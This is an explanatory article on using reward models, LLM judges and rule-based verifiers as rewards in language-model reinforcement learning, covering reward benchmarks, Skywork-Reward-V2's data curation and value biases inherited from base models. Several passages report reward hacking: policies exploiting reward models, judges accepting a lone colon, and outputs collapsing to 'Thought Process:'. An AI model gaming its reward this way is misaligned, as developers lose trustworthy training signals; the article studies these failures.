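# General reward models in place of verifiers, and how reward benchmarks rank them

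## How do a rule-based verifier and a reward model each score an answer?

Reinforcement learning is a stage in the training of a language model. The model writes answers, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that answers with high rewards become more likely. For an arithmetic problem, a short program can compute the reward by comparing the model's result with the right one. A letter or a piece of advice has no right version to compare with, so developers often use a reward model, a second neural network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. They can train one themselves or download a general one, and public rankings are meant to help them choose. How useful a ranking is depends on what the rewards mean, which is quite different for a program and a reward model.

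Suppose a user asks for a condolence note of under 80 words that avoids the word "loss". The request is the prompt and the note is the answer. The language model that writes the note is the policy, a term from older work on games and robots, where it meant a rule for choosing an action in a given situation. Here the whole note usually counts as one action and earns one reward. Anyone can check the two stated requirements by counting the words and searching for "loss", but the user also expects tact without asking for it.

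### Checking against a rule

A verifier is a procedure that checks an answer for correctness, and a rule-based verifier is one in the form of a program. For the note, the program counts the words and searches for the banned one. (Even this takes some care: a naive search for the letters l-o-s-s also rejects a note that mentions cherry blossom.) The usual reward has only two values. Writing x for the prompt and y for the answer:

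r_ver(x, y) = 1 if y matches the reference for x, and 0 otherwise

For a math problem, the reference is the known answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a prompt that asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. A program extracts the final number from the model's text and gives a reward of 1 if that number is 77, however the model arrived at it. For code, the program runs the answer against tests with known results and gives a reward of 1 if every test passes, though some developers give partial credit when only some pass.

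The condolence note counts as verifiable even though it has no reference text, only two conditions that many notes would satisfy. Lambert, who worked on the project that coined the term reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), recalls that the method was originally going to be called reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards. "Verifiable" is broader because it includes tasks that can be checked but have no single right answer.

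Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) used checks of this kind in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for ranking reward models. They added constraints such as "Answer without the letter u" to users' prompts and used small programs to separate the answers that complied from those that did not. They then went through the examples by hand to make sure that obeying the constraint had not spoiled the answer in some other way, which no program could check for them.

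A language model can also serve as a verifier if it scores answers against a reference. This is called a model-based verifier. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained policies on questions from many fields, where a correct answer can be worded in several ways. A small language model compared each final answer with the reference and gave 1 for a match, 0 for a mismatch and −0.5 if it could not find a final answer.

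The note "She was 91. These things happen. Regards, Tom." earns a 1 because it has eight words and none of them is "loss". A kind and well-judged note of 60 words also earns a 1, so the reward doesn't train the policy to prefer it.

### Scoring from preferences

To make the reward reflect tact, developers first collect two answers to each prompt. A person or another language model labels the better answer "chosen" and the worse one "rejected". The prompt and its two labeled answers are called a preference pair, and a typical dataset holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them.

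These marks are judgements, so they can be inconsistent or mistaken. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that labellers work under time pressure and are influenced by their cultural background, that two reasonable people may disagree, and that a labeller may reward a wrong answer because it sounds confident.

A reward model is trained on such preferences and scores answers without a reference. Developers usually build one by adding a small output layer to an ordinary language model. The model takes the prompt and one answer as input, and the added layer converts the network's internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word) into a single score.

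There is a gap to bridge here. The data record which of two notes is better, while the network has to output how good one note is. The standard bridge is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It assumes that each item i has a hidden positive strength p_i, and that item 1 wins against item 2 with probability

P(1 preferred to 2) = p_1 / (p_1 + p_2)

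An item three times as strong as its rival therefore wins three comparisons in four. Strengths must be positive, which is awkward for a network whose output can be any number, so one writes each strength as the exponential of a score, p_i = exp(r_i). That gives the form in which reward models use it:

P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(r_1) / (exp(r_1) + exp(r_2))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r_1) turns the right-hand side into 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_1 − r_2))). This is the logistic function σ applied to r_1 − r_2, so it depends only on the difference between the two scores.

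If a reward model gives a warm note a score of 2.0 and a correct but stiff note a score of 1.0, the exponentials of the scores are 7.39 and 2.72. The model then predicts that a labeller would choose the warm note with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Adding 5 to both scores raises the exponentials to 1,096.6 and 403.4, but the probability is still 1,096.6 / 1,500.0, or 73%.

So the scores have no absolute zero. A score of 2.0 or −1.0 could belong to either the best or the worst answer to its prompt. The constant may also differ from one prompt to the next. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states as a formal result that shifting all the scores for one prompt by the same amount leaves every predicted preference unchanged. If a condolence note scores 2.0 and an explanation of a tax form scores 4.0, the explanation is not necessarily the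 better piece of writing. Scores may happen to be comparable across prompts, since one network produces them all, but training on preference pairs never penalises the network when they aren't.

The gap between a reward model's scores for two answers to the same prompt predicts how likely labellers are to prefer the higher-scoring answer. A gap of 0 corresponds to a 50% chance, 1 to 73%, 2 to 88% and 3 to 95%. These probabilities don't measure how tactful either answer is.

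Training adjusts the network so that the preferences in the data become as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The loss is 0.31 if the chosen note scores 1.0 higher than the rejected one, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 1.31 if the chosen note scores 1.0 lower. The training program averages the loss over the dataset and adjusts the network to reduce it. Most developers record only which answer won, so narrow and overwhelming preferences count the same. Lambert notes that Meta added a term for preference strength in Llama 2, then dropped it in Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements from it at larger scale.

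Sun and Shen (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order, and that the Bradley-Terry formula is one of several ways to do this. That is true for picking the best of several answers. But training often weighs the score against a penalty, and then the size of the gaps between scores matters too.

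A generative reward model is a language model that writes out a judgement before it gives a score or picks a winner. An LLM judge is a general language model that a developer prompts to score or compare answers, without specially training it to do so. The two overlap, and Lambert treats them under one heading. He reproduces a well-known judge prompt with instructions to compare two responses for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, ignore their order and length, give a brief explanation, and end with a verdict of A, B or a tie. A developer can also give the judge a rubric, a written list of criteria to judge one at a time.

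### Using the score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes its reward from a reward model, and RLVR takes it from a verifier. With π for the policy, π_ref for a frozen copy of the policy from before training, and E for the average over prompts and over the answers the policy writes to them, the two objectives are:

| Method | What training maximises |
|---|---|
| RLHF | E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), where r is the reward model's score |
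| RLVR | E[ r_ver(x, y) ], where r_ver is 1 or 0 |

The second term in the RLHF row penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point. KL divergence measures how far it has moved by taking the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become and averaging over the policy's own answers. The developer sets β, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point. Malik and colleagues used a β of 0.05 in their main training runs. At that setting, an answer that has become ten times as likely loses 0.05 × ln 10, or about 0.12 points of reward.

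The penalty guards against overoptimisation, in which long training raises the reward model's score while the answers get worse. This can happen because the reward model only approximates what people want. Developers of RLVR systems frequently leave the penalty out, which Lambert attributes to their longer training runs and to a verifier's reward being less prone to overoptimisation. But the penalty does not define either method, since some RLVR systems keep it, and Yin and colleagues set β to zero in all their runs, including those with a reward model.

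The arbitrary constant in the scores doesn't change which policy is best under the RLHF objective, because adding 5 to every answer's score for one prompt raises the average by the same amount for every policy. Mixing the two kinds of reward in a single run can cause problems. In some experiments, Yin and colleagues combined a verifier for mathematics prompts with a reward model for chat prompts, and they divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring them closer to the verifier's scale.

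Most of the work in this literature uses one of two optimisation algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a second network to predict the reward, then makes an answer's tokens more likely where the result was better than predicted and less likely where it was worse. It also limits each update, so that pushing a token's probability further brings no gain once it has risen or fallen by more than a set proportion, commonly 20%.

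Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does not use the second network. Instead, the policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then makes answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely, under a similar cap.

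Four notes show what each kind of reward does under GRPO. The reward model's scores here are invented for illustration.

| Note | Verifier's reward | GRPO result | Reward model's score | GRPO result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, follows both rules | 1 | +0.58 | 2.0 | +0.62 |
| Stiff, follows both rules | 1 | +0.58 | 1.0 | +0.16 |
| Warm, contains "sorry for your loss" | 0 | −1.73 | 2.6 | +0.89 |
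| "She was 91. These things happen." | 1 | +0.58 | −3.0 | −1.67 |

With the verifier's reward, GRPO reinforces the callous note and the warm one equally. With the reward model's score, it makes the callous note less likely and most strongly reinforces the note that breaks the user's rule, because in that score a phrase people find comforting can easily outweigh an instruction to avoid it.

Once the policy keeps every note short and free of the banned word, the verifier gives all four a 1. Every difference from the average is then zero, and the policy learns nothing more from that prompt. Lambert reports that many developers therefore restrict training to problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. A reward model's scores almost never tie, so GRPO still favors some notes over others in every group, even if a grieving reader wouldn't notice the difference.

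A developer can also use a reward model without training the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N answers, the reward model scores each, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Each delivered answer therefore takes N answers' worth of computing. The four notes above score 2.0, 1.0, 2.6 and −3.0, so the system keeps the third, which contains the forbidden word. If the developer first discards any notes that fail the rule-based check, three remain and the system delivers the first.

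## When do developers use a reward model or an LLM judge instead of a rule?

Developers tend to consider the options for a reward in the same order. If a program can decide whether an answer is right, as with a word limit, they use the program. If it can't, but somebody has written down a correct answer, a language model can compare the policy's answer with that one. If no single answer is correct, as with a tactful condolence note, they rely on preferences, using a reward model or an LLM judge.

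### When a program can decide

Developers try rules first because they take little compute and give the same result every time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), an overview of fast decision-making components, adds that a rule is only as reliable as its correctness and coverage, and rules for checking answers usually fail on coverage. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) gives an example in which each of seven islands has treasure with probability 1/5, and the problem asks for the probability that exactly four do. A policy answered 0.028672, which equals the reference answer of 448/15625, but an exact-match checker gave it a 0.

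The same work compared two verifiers on a math model's answers to MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. The rule-based verifier wrongly rejected 52 answers and wrongly accepted none. The language model verifier wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168, including a garbled solution with nothing in its answer box.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of such errors. On mathematics, rule-based checkers have a precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) of at least 0.99. Their recall (the share of correct answers they accept) averages 0.86 to 0.93. On general science questions, recall drops to between 0.35 and 0.58, so roughly half of a policy's correct answers earn no reward.

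*TinyV* (2025) audited 226,000 answers that rules had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. It identifies natural language, in either the policy's answer or the reference, as the main cause of wrongful rejections. For example, a verifier that expects "12" may reject "twelve apples". Acceptance rates also depend heavily on how a verifier is configured. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which four configurations of widely used math verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically equivalent to the reference. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a study of math verifiers, found that rules reject more correct answers as the policy gets stronger.

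Test suites for code tend to err in the other direction and accept wrong code, because they only catch mistakes their writers thought of. In one study in the survey, an automated attacker looked for wrong patches that would pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. It found one for 28.5% of the tasks it tried.

How much does this matter for training? Gupta and Joshi use a simple formula for random errors. Suppose a verifier accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of correct ones. A correct answer then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a, so the gap that training learns from shrinks from 1 to

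J = 1 − a − b

A rule that rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones has a J of 0.9. If it also accepted 30% of wrong answers, J would be 0.6. Policies can often learn from much less. In one experiment, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, which makes J just 0.2, and the policy still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, against 75.9% with clean rewards. (A different model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed at 30%.)

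Random errors mostly slow learning, but errors that the policy can learn to trigger are more dangerous because training reinforces whatever triggers them. This is a good reason to keep a rule that rejects too many correct answers, or to repair it without loosening it much. *TinyV* keeps the rule and has a small language model recheck only the answers that the rule rejects. According to Gupta and Joshi, this raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% slower, though nobody has reported how often the small model accepts a wrong answer.

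### When there is a reference answer

In many fields people can write down a correct answer but can't list every way of phrasing it. For *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2026) took 638,000 Chinese college exam questions from 48 subjects, removed the multiple-choice options, and trained policies to write free-form answers. One question quotes Laozi saying that a sage knows the world without leaving home, and asks what view this expresses. The reference answer is that it "denies the decisive role of practice in understanding", which very few students would phrase in exactly those words.

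One alternative to exact matching is a verifier model with 7 billion parameters. It reads the question, the reference answer and the last line of the policy's answer, then outputs 1 for a match or 0 for a mismatch. In the "soft" version, the reward is the probability the verifier gives to 1, divided by the total probability it gives to 1 and 0. An answer it rates 70% likely to match gets a reward of 0.7.

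As the training set grew from 20,000 to 100,000 questions, the accuracy of policies trained with the rule fell from 26.2% to 16.9%, while the accuracy of those trained with the verifier rose from 30.8% to 35.0%. More data should help, so the fall suggests that a rule with poor coverage can make a policy worse rather than just slow its learning. The rule's errors here systematically favor correct answers that are worded like the reference.

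Better coverage explains only part of the verifier's advantage. In the main experiment, the rule gave 24.2%, the verifier's binary reward (1 or 0) gave 27.3%, and its soft reward gave 31.2%, so more than half of the gain came from grading answers on a continuous scale. The 72-billion-parameter model that judged the test answers had also supplied the labels for training the 7B verifier, which could bias the results in the verifier's favor. I'm less worried about this because the larger model agreed with human markers on 93% of 500 answers.

 

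How well a rule works depends more on the form of the reference answer than on the subject, so rules can fall short even in mathematics. Su and colleagues also used school math questions whose reference answers average 34 to 54 words, compared with about one word in the usual math benchmarks. On these questions, the policy trained with a rule scored 58.9%, and the one trained with a verifier scored 64.8%.

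Model-based verifiers tend to fail by accepting responses they should reject. Gupta and Joshi report that some LLM judges approve a response consisting of a single colon, and that in one training run 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". *From Accuracy to Robustness* found that model-based verifiers were more accurate than rules on a fixed set of answers but easier to exploit during training. It recommends using rules where they have both high precision and high recall, and combining them with a model elsewhere. It also recommends verifiers that output a verdict directly over those that write out their reasoning.

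The verifier also has to stay in memory throughout training. In *Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) remove it by rewarding the policy according to the probability it gives to the reference answer, but someone still has to write that answer.

### When there is only preference

Some tasks have no reference answer, such as writing a condolence note, a short story, or advice on how to break bad news to a colleague. The reward then has to come from preferences, and the usual failure is that the policy learns surface features that the scorer happens to favor. Some developers first break such a task into a rubric. One reason is that a single score doesn't show why an answer earned it, as Shan and Shao (2026) point out in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*.

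Developers download a ready-made reward model mostly for practical reasons: they avoid the work of building one and can start scoring answers the same day. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes that work. For its helpfulness model, DeepSeek collected 66,000 preference pairs and had another of its language models judge each pair four times, for a total of 264,000 judgements, not counting the pairs it discarded. A separate safety model needed "safe" or "unsafe" labels on answers to 106,000 prompts.

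Each score also takes little compute, unless the reward model is generative and writes out a judgement. *AgentOmnia* (2026), a report on training models for multi-step tasks, identifies writing judgements as a primary bottleneck on training speed.

A human panel would be far slower still. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report from the Chinese company StepFun, describes generating 4,096 answers in every round of training, eight for each of 512 preference prompts. At one minute per answer, one person would need about 68 hours to rate the answers from just one of a run's many rounds.

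A panel of recently bereaved people could tell a developer whether condolence notes are comforting. A general reward model can only reproduce the preferences in its training data, which may have contained few condolence notes or none. Before training starts, a developer could reasonably have the panel judge a few hundred pairs of notes and check whether the ready-made model's rankings match.

A tailored model falls between the two. Developers can train it on the policy's own answers and on house rules, such as never bringing up religion unless the user does. Su and colleagues report an encouraging result with a 7B verifier fine-tuned on 160,000 judgements from the 72B model. It trained policies about as well as the 72B model did, and better under GRPO. However, their experiments tested matching answers to references, and tact may be harder to transfer from one model to another.

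### What developers report

Many later systems followed *DeepSeek-R1* in using rules for some tasks and reward models for others. For mathematics, code and logic, DeepSeek used rules to check the answer and its format. It avoided neural reward models for these tasks, saying that policies exploit them in long training runs and that retraining them is expensive. For general requests, it used reward models for helpfulness and safety, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage.

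DeepSeek had already tried a general language model as a judge. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using DeepSeek-V3 to give feedback on its own answers to open-ended questions. To support this choice, the report cites the model's average scores on RewardBench (the predecessor of RewardBench 2), which were 87.0 from single judgements and 89.6 from a vote among six.

In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), rules and test cases still handle tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, DeepSeek replaced conventional reward models with the policy itself, which acts as a generative reward model guided by rubrics. DeepSeek trains the policy to both answer and judge through reinforcement learning. The report claims that this gives highly robust scoring with only a small set of human annotations, but it gives no figures to support this. Because the same network answers and judges, the policy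 may share its judge's blind spots.

StepFun uses all three options most explicitly. In *Step 3.5 Flash*, rules check logic, code and instruction following, and model-based verifiers check science and mathematics. Over 450 training steps on an internal model, the model-based verifiers beat a standard rule-based math checker by 2.0% on average, about the same gain as *TinyV*'s.

For tasks without a verifiable answer, StepFun uses a generative reward model that compares each answer with a fixed reference response. The reference is a baseline to beat, rather than the correct answer, as it would be for a verifier. The reward model outputs its confidence that the policy's answer would win, StepFun subtracts a penalty for excess length, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts the result into a win rate between 0 and 1. Answers with invented citations or overconfident claims get zero. Another model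 lowers the reward model's training reward when it picks the right winner for a bad reason. In StepFun's tests, this improved results by 0.5% to 3% on every benchmark.

*GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, describes combining rules with two kinds of reward model for general requests such as writing, translation and role-play. Rules are precise, but they cover only what can be written as a rule. Reward models that output a single score are efficient and give steady signals, but policies exploit them more easily. Generative reward models are harder to exploit, but their scores are noisier. The developers also add answers written by human experts, because they found that training only on model-written text made the policy verbose and formulaic.

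The developers in these reports built their own reward models. DeepSeek trained a reward model and then turned the policy into one, StepFun fine-tuned its judge from its own language model, and Zhipu AI describes building its system itself. Most of the evidence on public reward models comes from academic groups, who need a scorer that other researchers can download. Their results are the best guide available for choosing a public model, but they are limited evidence of how well a large developer's private judge works.

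### Mixing rewards in one run

A single run often contains math problems, coding tasks and ordinary chat, so the training program has to send each prompt to the right reward. In *AgentOmnia*, a router uses information attached to the task to choose rules, rubrics or both. If the rule-based check fails to run, the router passes the answer to an LLM judge.

Training then has to use rewards on different scales. A verifier gives 0 or 1, while a reward model's scores might run from −3.0 to 2.6, as they did for the four condolence notes. GRPO reduces this mismatch by dividing by the standard deviation within each group, so multiplying every score for a prompt by ten doesn't change the advantages.

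Other algorithms skip the division. For example, the objective that *GLM-5* gives for its multi-step tasks only subtracts the group's average. For the four notes, this would give values between −3.65 and +1.95 with the reward model, but only between −0.75 and +0.25 with the verifier. In a mixed run, prompts scored by the reward model would therefore influence the policy several times as strongly as those scored by the verifier.

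Su and colleagues saw a similar result with an untuned 7B model as their soft verifier. Policies reached 27.1% under GRPO, but 10.9% and 0.3% under two algorithms that don't normally divide by the standard deviation. They suspect that small models assign correct answers probabilities that are too low. GRPO's division would enlarge the small differences between those probabilities, which is consistent with its higher score.

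Dividing doesn't help when the developer adds together two rewards for the same prompt. The table shows how GRPO treats the four notes when the total reward is the verifier's 0 or 1 plus the reward model's score, either at full size or scaled down.

| Note | Full score | Score ÷ 4 | Score ÷ 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, follows both rules | +0.80 | +1.19 | +0.82 |
| Stiff, follows both rules | +0.30 | +0.69 | +0.69 |
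| Warm, contains "sorry for your loss" | +0.60 | −0.53 | −1.68 |
| "She was 91. These things happen." | −1.70 | −1.35 | +0.17 |

At full size, the reward model's score outweighs the rule, and GRPO reinforces the note with the banned word. Dividing the score by 20, as Yin and colleagues did when they mixed math and chat prompts, makes the rule so dominant here that GRPO slightly reinforces the callous note. Dividing by 4 discourages both notes, but might not work for a different set of four.

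Some developers avoid the problem by putting every reward on the same range. *AgentOmnia* converts both rules and rubrics to 0 or 1, Su and colleagues keep their soft reward between 0 and 1, and StepFun's win rate also falls between 0 and 1. But a shared range doesn't guarantee that the rewards have equal influence. If the policy's answers are about as good as StepFun's fixed response, an improvement of one point on the Bradley-Terry scale raises the win rate from 50% to 73%. If they are already three points better, the same improvement raises it only from 95% to 98%, so the policy gains little by improving when the fixed response is weak.

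*DeepSeek-V4* replaces the mixed run with two stages. DeepSeek first trains more than ten specialists, one for each domain, each with its own rewards. It then trains a single model to match the specialists' word-by-word probabilities on text that the single model writes. The specialists' rewards don't have to share a scale, but DeepSeek still has to decide how much weight to give each specialist.

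## Where does an off-the-shelf reward model get its preferences?

An off-the-shelf reward model gets its preferences from the preference pairs in its training data and from the language model its developers started with. Skywork-Reward-V2, a widely used family of public reward models from the Chinese company Skywork AI, is a good example because its developers describe their data in unusual detail.

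### From 40 million pairs to a reward model

For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. (The paper appeared at the ICLR 2026 conference as *Human-AI Curation Synergy*.) Language models wrote the prompt, the answers or both in over 99% of the pairs, and over 95% are in English. Requests for information and coding tasks make up 73% of the data. Creative writing, the category most likely to include condolence notes, makes up 4%.

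The original labels were of very mixed quality, so most of the work went into deciding which to trust. In the first stage, language models noted each pair's task type, whether the choice was objective, how controversial it was, what a user would want from the answer, and a guideline for choosing. Human annotators then checked some of the pairs and corrected these descriptions. They had to look up facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code, but they made the final choice themselves. Liu and colleagues call the results gold labels.

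Language models labeled other pairs, and the team trained a reward model on those and tested it on the gold ones. To choose what to label next, the team retrieved up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool for each gold pair the reward model got wrong, but only three for a pair it got right with 70% confidence. Language models labeled the new pairs after seeing similar examples with human labels. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs.

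Liu and colleagues say that fewer than 500,000 pairs went through full human verification. The true number may be much lower, because fewer than 20 people together made 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for roughly nine months, or about 80,000 to 120,000 in total.

The second stage covered the remaining tens of millions of pairs and involved no people. The team trained a "gold" reward model on the human-verified pairs alone. A pair could stay if its original label agreed with the gold reward model and with either the best reward model from the first stage or a group of LLM judges. In all, 26 million pairs remained after both stages, so human-verified pairs make up at most 2% of the final data.

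Liu and colleagues trained their models conventionally, using only the Bradley-Terry loss and starting from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They trained seven of the eight released models on the 26 million pairs. For the eighth, an experimental release, they also used discarded pairs with "chosen" and "rejected" swapped, which raised its average over seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. This suggests that many public preference pairs are the wrong way round, at least by the benchmarks' standards. The team says it had no budget to check the swapped pairs properly.

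### What the human annotators added

In experiments on an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs, Liu and colleagues found that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the initial data brought almost no improvement. But about 290,000 curated pairs were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier public reward model, which had 70 billion.

In the first round of curation, filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could easily be noise. Human filtering raised it by 2.3. A second experiment varied what the annotators had to work with:

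| Human annotation | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting reward model) | 71.0 |
| Annotators see only the conversation and two answers | 71.4 |
| They also see the description and guideline | 72.1 |
| They also use search engines and language models | 74.2 |

So people's unaided choices added little, and most of the gain came from helping them check the answers. We would expect this if the benchmarks mostly test things that can be checked. The result is weaker evidence that the annotators improved the labels on matters of taste.

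The gold labels also differ from what people choose without language-model tools. Annotators who relabeled gold pairs this way agreed with the original labels on 81% of the objective pairs and 76% of the subjective ones, while LLM judges guided by similar gold examples agreed on 93% and 84%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators follow a guideline for each pair instead of giving their own preferences, and that this may miss minority views.

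These preferences come from the labels that language models gave to much of the public data, a guideline that language models drafted, and the judgement of fewer than 20 people who applied that guideline.

### What changes with the base model, the data and the training time

The Skywork ablations mostly vary the data. Malik and colleagues also varied the base model, the language model from which the reward model starts. They trained 120 reward models for *RewardBench 2* on two sets of preferences, separately and together. The Tulu set has 270,000 pairs judged by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The Skywork set has 80,000 pairs curated from existing datasets, and an updated version was the seed for Skywork-Reward-V2.

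The table gives the best result for each combination of base model and training data, across two base models. For the four skills shown, a score is the percentage of prompts on which the reward model rates the one right answer highest out of four. "Focus" means answering the question the user asked.

| Base model | Preference data | Average, six skills | Factuality | Math | Safety | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
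| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 75.4 | 63.9 | 86.7 | 76.2 |
| | Skywork | 70.5 | 62.5 | 66.7 | 92.0 | 92.3 |
| | Both | 72.8 | 74.3 | 61.7 | 89.6 | 90.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Tulu | 63.7 | 69.1 | 64.5 | 78.4 | 76.0 |
| | Skywork | 64.5 | 60.6 | 71.6 | 83.6 | 83.4 |
| | Both | 73.3 | 74.7 | 71.6 | 79.8 | 81.4 |

The choice of training data can greatly change a reward model's scores on individual skills. With the Llama model, replacing the Tulu set with the Skywork set lowers the factuality score by 13 points and raises the focus score by 16, while the average barely changes. Malik and colleagues found that combining the sets gave the best average for every base model they tried it with.

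In mathematics, the base model mattered more. The Qwen-based reward model scored 71.6% with both datasets, ahead of the Llama-based one of similar size (61.7%) and even one built on Llama 3.1 70B (69.9%). Malik and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's strength in mathematics, which is plausible, since a model that can solve a problem is better able to spot a wrong solution. They did not test this explanation separately, but another comparison supports it. When they trained the pretrained-only versions of Qwen and Llama on the same preference data, the scores were 68.3% and 61.2%, so most of Qwen's advantage was present before instruction tuning.

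The lead over the 70B model is weak evidence, because the math section has 183 prompts and 1.7 points is a difference of three problems. Qwen's lead over the smaller Llama also shrinks to 0.6 points when both are trained on the Tulu set alone.

Training a base model after pretraining also affects the reward model built on it. With both datasets, a reward model built on the pretrained Llama 8B averaged 64.9, while one built on the version Meta had trained to follow instructions averaged 72.8.

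Malik and colleagues also varied the number of epochs, or passes through the training data. Developers usually stop after one because they worry that the reward model will memorize its examples. In four of the five settings compared, a second epoch raised the average score by 0.3 to 3.5 points. In the fifth, which used by far the largest learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the network), it lowered the score by 2.7 points. A third epoch never improved on the second.

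In another experiment, Malik and colleagues had reward models rank answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. The reward models ranked answers from their own base model, or its close relatives, slightly higher than other reward models did. This bias appeared regardless of which preference data the reward models were trained on.

### Values inherited from the base model

If a base model passes on its mathematical ability and a preference for its own writing to a reward model, it may also pass on its values. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson et al., 2026) tested ten public reward models, six built on Llama and four on Google's Gemma. Each model scored a fixed list of words as answers to 54 versions of a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Half of the versions asked for the worst thing instead.

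The words came from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure two broad kinds of concern, agency and communion. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as "freedom" and "success", and communion covers relationships, with words such as "love" and "family". When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized, 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

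The difference also appears among the ten highest-scoring words from the full vocabulary. For the Gemma-based models, an average of five were communion words and none were agency words. For the Llama-based models, an average of 3.7 were communion words and 2.3 were agency words.

Ten models is a small sample, and several share a developer or training data. Christian and colleagues therefore looked for the same difference in the underlying language models. They started from a known result about the RLHF objective, which is that the best possible policy under it is

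π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

In words, training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. One can also run the formula backwards. For any two language models, there is a reward that would turn the first into the second:

r(x, y) = β · log(π_2(y | x) / π_1(y | x)) + a constant for each prompt

With Gemma as the first model and Llama as the second, this gives the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. The raw formula can produce huge values for words that neither model is likely to say, so Christian and colleagues dropped β and the constant and weighted the logarithm by the word's average probability under the two models. If Gemma answers "Freedom" 5% of the time and Llama 40% (invented figures), the score is 0.225 × ln 8, or about 0.47. A junk word whose probability rises a thousandfold, from one in a trillion to one in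 a billion, scores almost zero.

By this measure, "Freedom" scored highest of more than 85,000 tokens in the first comparison, which used small models. "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models tested, and the gap generally grew with model size. The bias therefore exists before anyone trains a reward model.

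More preference data can narrow the gap between reward models built on different base models. Christian and colleagues trained reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma on identical data with identical settings. With about 77,000 Skywork pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third or so of training and then persisted. On another dataset, roughly 100,000 pairs or more were needed to largely remove the difference between Llama and Gemma. But reward models built on Qwen favoured communion even more than Gemma's did, and 100,000 pairs did not make them match either of the others.

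Another team's public reward models still showed a wide gap after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs. That team's method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, and it may also preserve the base model's values.

It is unclear whether the 26 million pairs behind Skywork-Reward-V2 are enough to override preferences inherited from the base model, because Christian and colleagues tested only the previous generation of Skywork models. The newer dataset is hundreds of times larger, but most of it concerns facts and code, which probably do little to determine how a model ranks freedom against love. A developer choosing between the Llama and Qwen versions could run the one-word test on both in an afternoon. The test measures reward scores only for single words, so the effect on a policy that writes longer text, such as letters, could be larger or smaller.

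### Preferences that differ from user to user

The biases above concern the general preferences a reward model learns, but people also want different things from an answer to the same question. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models account for these differences. Its questions about arts, lifestyle and society come from an existing dataset that lists what each user wanted the answer to cover. A language model wrote the chosen answer using that list, then wrote the rejected answer under instructions to avoid everything on the list while still responding to the question.

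Human annotators rated both answers in all 2,830 pairs on a scale of 1 to 5. The chosen answers averaged between 4.84 and 4.93 across the three subject areas for meeting the user's personal criteria, and the rejected ones between 1.44 and 1.49. The two groups were much closer in general quality. In the society questions, for example, the chosen answers averaged 4.97 for helpfulness and the rejected ones 4.30. Ma and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the case when they describe the pairs as differing only in personal fit.

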